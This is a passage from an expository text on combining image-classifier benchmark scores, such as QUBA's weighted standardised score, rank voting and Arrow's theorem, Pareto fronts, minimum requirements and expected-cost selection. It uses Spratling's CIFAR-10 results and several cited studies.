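where both sums run over the nine properties. For property i, sᵢ is the network's score, μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation over the 326 networks, and wᵢ is a weight that the user can change. Hesse and colleagues leave out the top and bottom 10% of networks when they estimate μᵢ and σᵢ, so that a few extreme results don't distort them. They reverse the sign for calibration error and parameters, where lower is better. A QUBA score of 1 means that the network is one standard deviation better than average,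 taking the weighted properties together.

By default, accuracy, calibration, class balance and the number of parameters each have a weight of 1. The three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, and object focus and shape bias have 1/2 each. A network's size therefore counts as much as its resistance to attacks, corruptions and changes of domain combined. That may suit a phone app, but a hospital with a large server would probably care much less about size.

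The best five networks on the default weights are close together:

| Network | QUBA | Accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Calibration error | Class balance | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.0039 | 0.83 | 87 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.0130 | 0.93 | 69 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.0023 | 0.81 | 88 |
| Hiera-B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.0130 | 0.93 | 51 |
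| EfficientNet-B6 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.0048 | 0.82 | 43 |

Hiera-B-Plus comes second overall because its excellent class balance makes up for its poor calibration. Its calibration error is more than five times that of ConvNeXtV2-B, so the overall score would mislead someone who needs the model's confidence to match its accuracy. Unusually low confidence in every class could explain both the class balance and the poor calibration, and the same may be true of the vision-language models.

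Hesse and colleagues tested how the recommendations depend on the weights by doubling the weight of one property or group of properties at a time. EVA02-B/14 came first under five of the weightings. Doubling the weight of accuracy, robustness, calibration or the two shortcut measures left the top five much the same, with slight changes in order. When class balance counted double, the Hiera family dominated.

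This is reassuring for users whose priorities are near the default, but doubling a weight is a mild change. Doubling the weight on accuracy, for example, raises its share of the total from 17% to 29%. A user who wants to classify sketches and cares little about model size has quite different priorities. CLIP-L/14, with its 427 million parameters and poor calibration, ranks 243rd by default, but its domain robustness is 1.04, compared with 0.86 for EVA02-B/14.

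### Why the pool of models matters

The means in the QUBA formula cancel out when two networks are compared, so they don't affect which one scores higher. The standard deviations can affect this, because dividing by σᵢ gives each point of property i an effective weight of wᵢ/σᵢ. A property therefore counts for less per point if the networks in the pool differ widely on it.

With equal weights and Spratling's five methods as the pool, the baseline has a slightly better standardised score than noise training. If adversarial training is left out, noise training moves ahead, even though neither method's raw scores have changed. Without the adversarially trained network, the standard deviation on attacked images falls from 24 points to 10, so noise training's 26-point lead there equals 2.5 standard deviations instead of 1.1.

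The ranking is much more stable with a pool of 326 networks. Hesse and colleagues drew 100 of them at random, recalculated the means and standard deviations, and ranked all 326 again. Over five draws, the average rank correlation was 0.97. But each draw came from the same collection, so the check doesn't cover pools with a different make-up, such as many more adversarially trained networks.

Hesse and colleagues want later papers to keep the published means and standard deviations, so that adding a new network doesn't change the scores of old ones. This makes scores comparable across papers, but the weight of each property still depends on which networks were available when they made their collection.

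### Ranks, votes and Arrow's theorem

Another way to avoid mixing units is to discard the sizes of the scores and keep only the order. Each test then works like a voter who ranks the classifiers. The most obvious rule is a majority vote on each pair. Applied to three of Spratling's methods and three of his tests, it fails to produce a winner:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | RegMixup, 93.3% | PixMix, 92.9% | Random noise, 89.2% |
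| Corrupted | PixMix, 85.4% | Random noise, 84.9% | RegMixup, 82.2% |
| Attacked | Random noise, 29.6% | RegMixup, 14.8% | PixMix, 5.6% |

Whichever of RegMixup, PixMix and noise training a developer picks, one of the other two beats it on two of the three tests. RegMixup beats PixMix on clean and attacked images, PixMix beats noise training on clean and corrupted images, and noise training beats RegMixup on corrupted and attacked images.

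The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Suppose there are at least three models and a rule may use only the order in which each test ranks them. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent overall order for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every test ranks model A above model B, so does the overall order.
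- No single test always decides the result.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank A against B.

Averaging the ranks avoids cycles but breaks the last condition. In the table above, all three methods have an average rank of 2. If the tester adds the baseline, which comes second on clean images and last on the other two tests, RegMixup still averages 2, but PixMix and noise training worsen to 2.33. RegMixup now wins because the baseline was added, even though the baseline loses to each of the other three methods by majority vote.

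Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found both problems in published results for language models. They examined exam-style questions in 57 subjects from HELM, a set of benchmarks that records speed and output length as well as accuracy. They searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found cycles in 51 subjects. When they averaged the ranks, adding one model changed the order of others in 44 subjects. In history, for example, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already on the list, moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth.

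Cycles are less common than those searches suggest. When Gordienko and colleagues tested many sets of models and measures, pairwise majority gave a consistent order in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It always gave a consistent order with three measures of accuracy, which mostly agree, and did so in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. It also gives a consistent order for Spratling's data once all five types of image are counted, and that order is the same as with the arithmetic mean.

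For the cases that remain, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other one. If there isn't one, they suggest reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. In the three-test example, that group is RegMixup, PixMix and noise training, which rules out the baseline and adversarial training.

Votes also don't reflect the size of a difference. The cycle depends on PixMix beating noise training by 0.4 points on corrupted images and RegMixup beating PixMix by 0.35 points on clean ones. Either lead could be due to chance, yet each counts as much as noise training's 24-point lead over PixMix on attacked images.

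### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to an average of scores, because an average uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Adding a sixth method to Spratling's table can't change the means of the other five. But averaging requires a common scale, so someone has to decide that a point on clean images is worth a point on television static. Using DAR for both gives them the same units but doesn't show that the points are equally valuable or equally easy to gain. The five methods differ by 8 points on clean images and by 86 on unrecognisable ones, so the unrecognisable images have far more influence on the average.

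Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how much rankings depend on such choices. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's labels with random ones. If half the labels are random, a ten-point lead shrinks to about five points, but the models' expected order on that task stays the same, so the change affects only the task's weight. For benchmarks that average ranks, they ranked the top fifth of the models and then added the weaker ones.

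They compared this sensitivity with diversity, which is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. Across 18 benchmarks, including some for images, the more diverse ones tended to be more sensitive. None had a better trade-off between the two than a simple mixture of two useless benchmarks, one that repeats a single task and one that ranks models at random.

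That evidence comes from existing benchmarks and doesn't prove that a better one is impossible. But it is a particular problem for robustness benchmarks, which are meant to include properties that may conflict. For example, adversarial training ranks first on Spratling's attacked images and last on his other four types. A benchmark made of clean CIFAR-10 images and two rebuilt versions of the same test set would probably give a very stable ranking but miss most of the failures that Spratling found.

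The choice of tasks can change which model ranks first, even if the weighting stays the same. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked 32 image models on VTAB, which measures how well pretrained networks adapt to 19 tasks. The tasks cover ordinary photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and questions about the structure of a scene, such as the number of objects. A different model ranked first in each of these three groups. On average, the ranking from a single task had a correlation of about 0.6 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative.

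Dehghani and colleagues also point out that two of the VTAB tasks use the same pictures, which gives those pictures extra weight. They argue that averaging favours all-rounders over models that excel at one thing, although that may be exactly what a particular user needs.

Developers can also exploit the formula. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a benchmark's own data as a way to manipulate the vote. With Spratling's average, ten more points on any type of image add two points to the total, so a developer who only wanted a higher total would work on whichever type was easiest to improve.

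### Profiles, limits and costs

The simplest alternative is to publish the full profile, the list of separate scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) writes it as R(f) = (R₁(f), …, R_d(f)), where each entry is the expected loss of model f on one criterion. Users, who know what the classifier is for, choose weights w₁ to w_d and calculate an aggregate risk, Σ wⱼRⱼ(f). A profile loses the least information, but it doesn't show which classifier to use, and 326 networks with nine scores each are more than most readers can compare by eye.

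A Pareto front can shorten the list of classifiers without any weights. It removes a classifier only if another is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) notes that often no option is best on every criterion, and in that case more than one option remains. With Spratling's CIFAR-10 scores, the front removes no classifiers. The baseline remains only because it is 0.3 points better than PixMix on clean images, although PixMix does better on every other test. Ignoring differences of less than half a point would remove the baseline, but someone would have to choose that tolerance.

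**Minimum requirements** prevent a strong result on one test from making up for an unacceptable result on another. If a shop needs at least 90% on clean images, 80% on corrupted ones and 70% on novel classes, the baseline and PixMix qualify. RegMixup fails with 69.4% on novel classes, which shows how arbitrary a sharp limit can be. Requirements can also show that no available method is good enough. None of the five methods reaches 50% on every type of image, which can't be seen from any of the averages.

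Expected cost is the best basis for a choice when the developer knows how the classifier will be used. Let p_t be the share of type t among the images it will receive and c_t the average cost of a mistake on that type. The expected cost per image is

Σ p_t · c_t · (1 − DAR_t),

where the sum runs over the types. Two invented uses give opposite answers. In the first, a shop's app receives 800 clean images, 150 corrupted ones and 50 of novel classes, and every mistake costs 1. In the second, a marketplace checks photographs from sellers, some of whom try to deceive it. It receives 900 clean images and 100 attacked ones, and a mistake on an attacked image costs 10.

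| Training | Cost per 1,000 images, shop app | Cost per 1,000 images, marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96 | 1,026 |
| Random noise | 133 | 801 |
| Adversarial | 171 | **445** |
| PixMix | **85** | 1,008 |
| RegMixup | 96 | 913 |

Mistakes made with adversarial training do twice as much harm as those made with PixMix in the app, and less than half as much in the marketplace. The calculation also shows that, if all mistakes are equally harmful, Spratling's plain average ranks the methods correctly for a system in which a fifth of the images are attacked and another fifth are unrecognisable, though few systems receive that mix.

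Developers rarely know exactly how much each kind of mistake costs, but they may not need to. In the marketplace, adversarial training is the cheapest of the five once a mistake on an attacked image costs about 1.3 times as much as one on a clean image. If the ratio is clearly higher than that, its exact value doesn't affect the choice.

The formula still treats all mistakes on one type of image alike. About 4.7 of the baseline's 6.8 mistakes per 100 clean images are correct labels that it withheld, and the other 2.1 are wrong labels that it gave. A person can correct the first kind by looking at the photograph, while the second kind may go unnoticed. A more careful calculation would weight the two kinds separately and include the time people spend on rejected images. It would also use the weighted total to choose the threshold, for the same reason that selective risk at the planned coverage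 is more useful to an operator than AURC.

Expected cost is less suitable when the mix of images is unknown or attackers can change it. If sellers learn that the marketplace's classifier is weak against attacks, the share of attacked images will rise. Requiring a minimum accuracy on attacked images protects against this better than an expected cost based on last year's share. The developer can set such minimums first and then choose the classifier with the lowest expected cost among those that meet them.

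A public benchmark can't do this calculation for everyone, because its users have different images and costs. It can publish the full profile, with accepted and rejected images counted separately, and let users enter their own weights. If it also publishes an overall score, it should state the weights and show which classifiers would rank first under other reasonable weights. PixMix still ranks first in Spratling's average after the change of threshold, but not when attacks are given more weight, and a developer who expects attacks needs to know that before choosing it.
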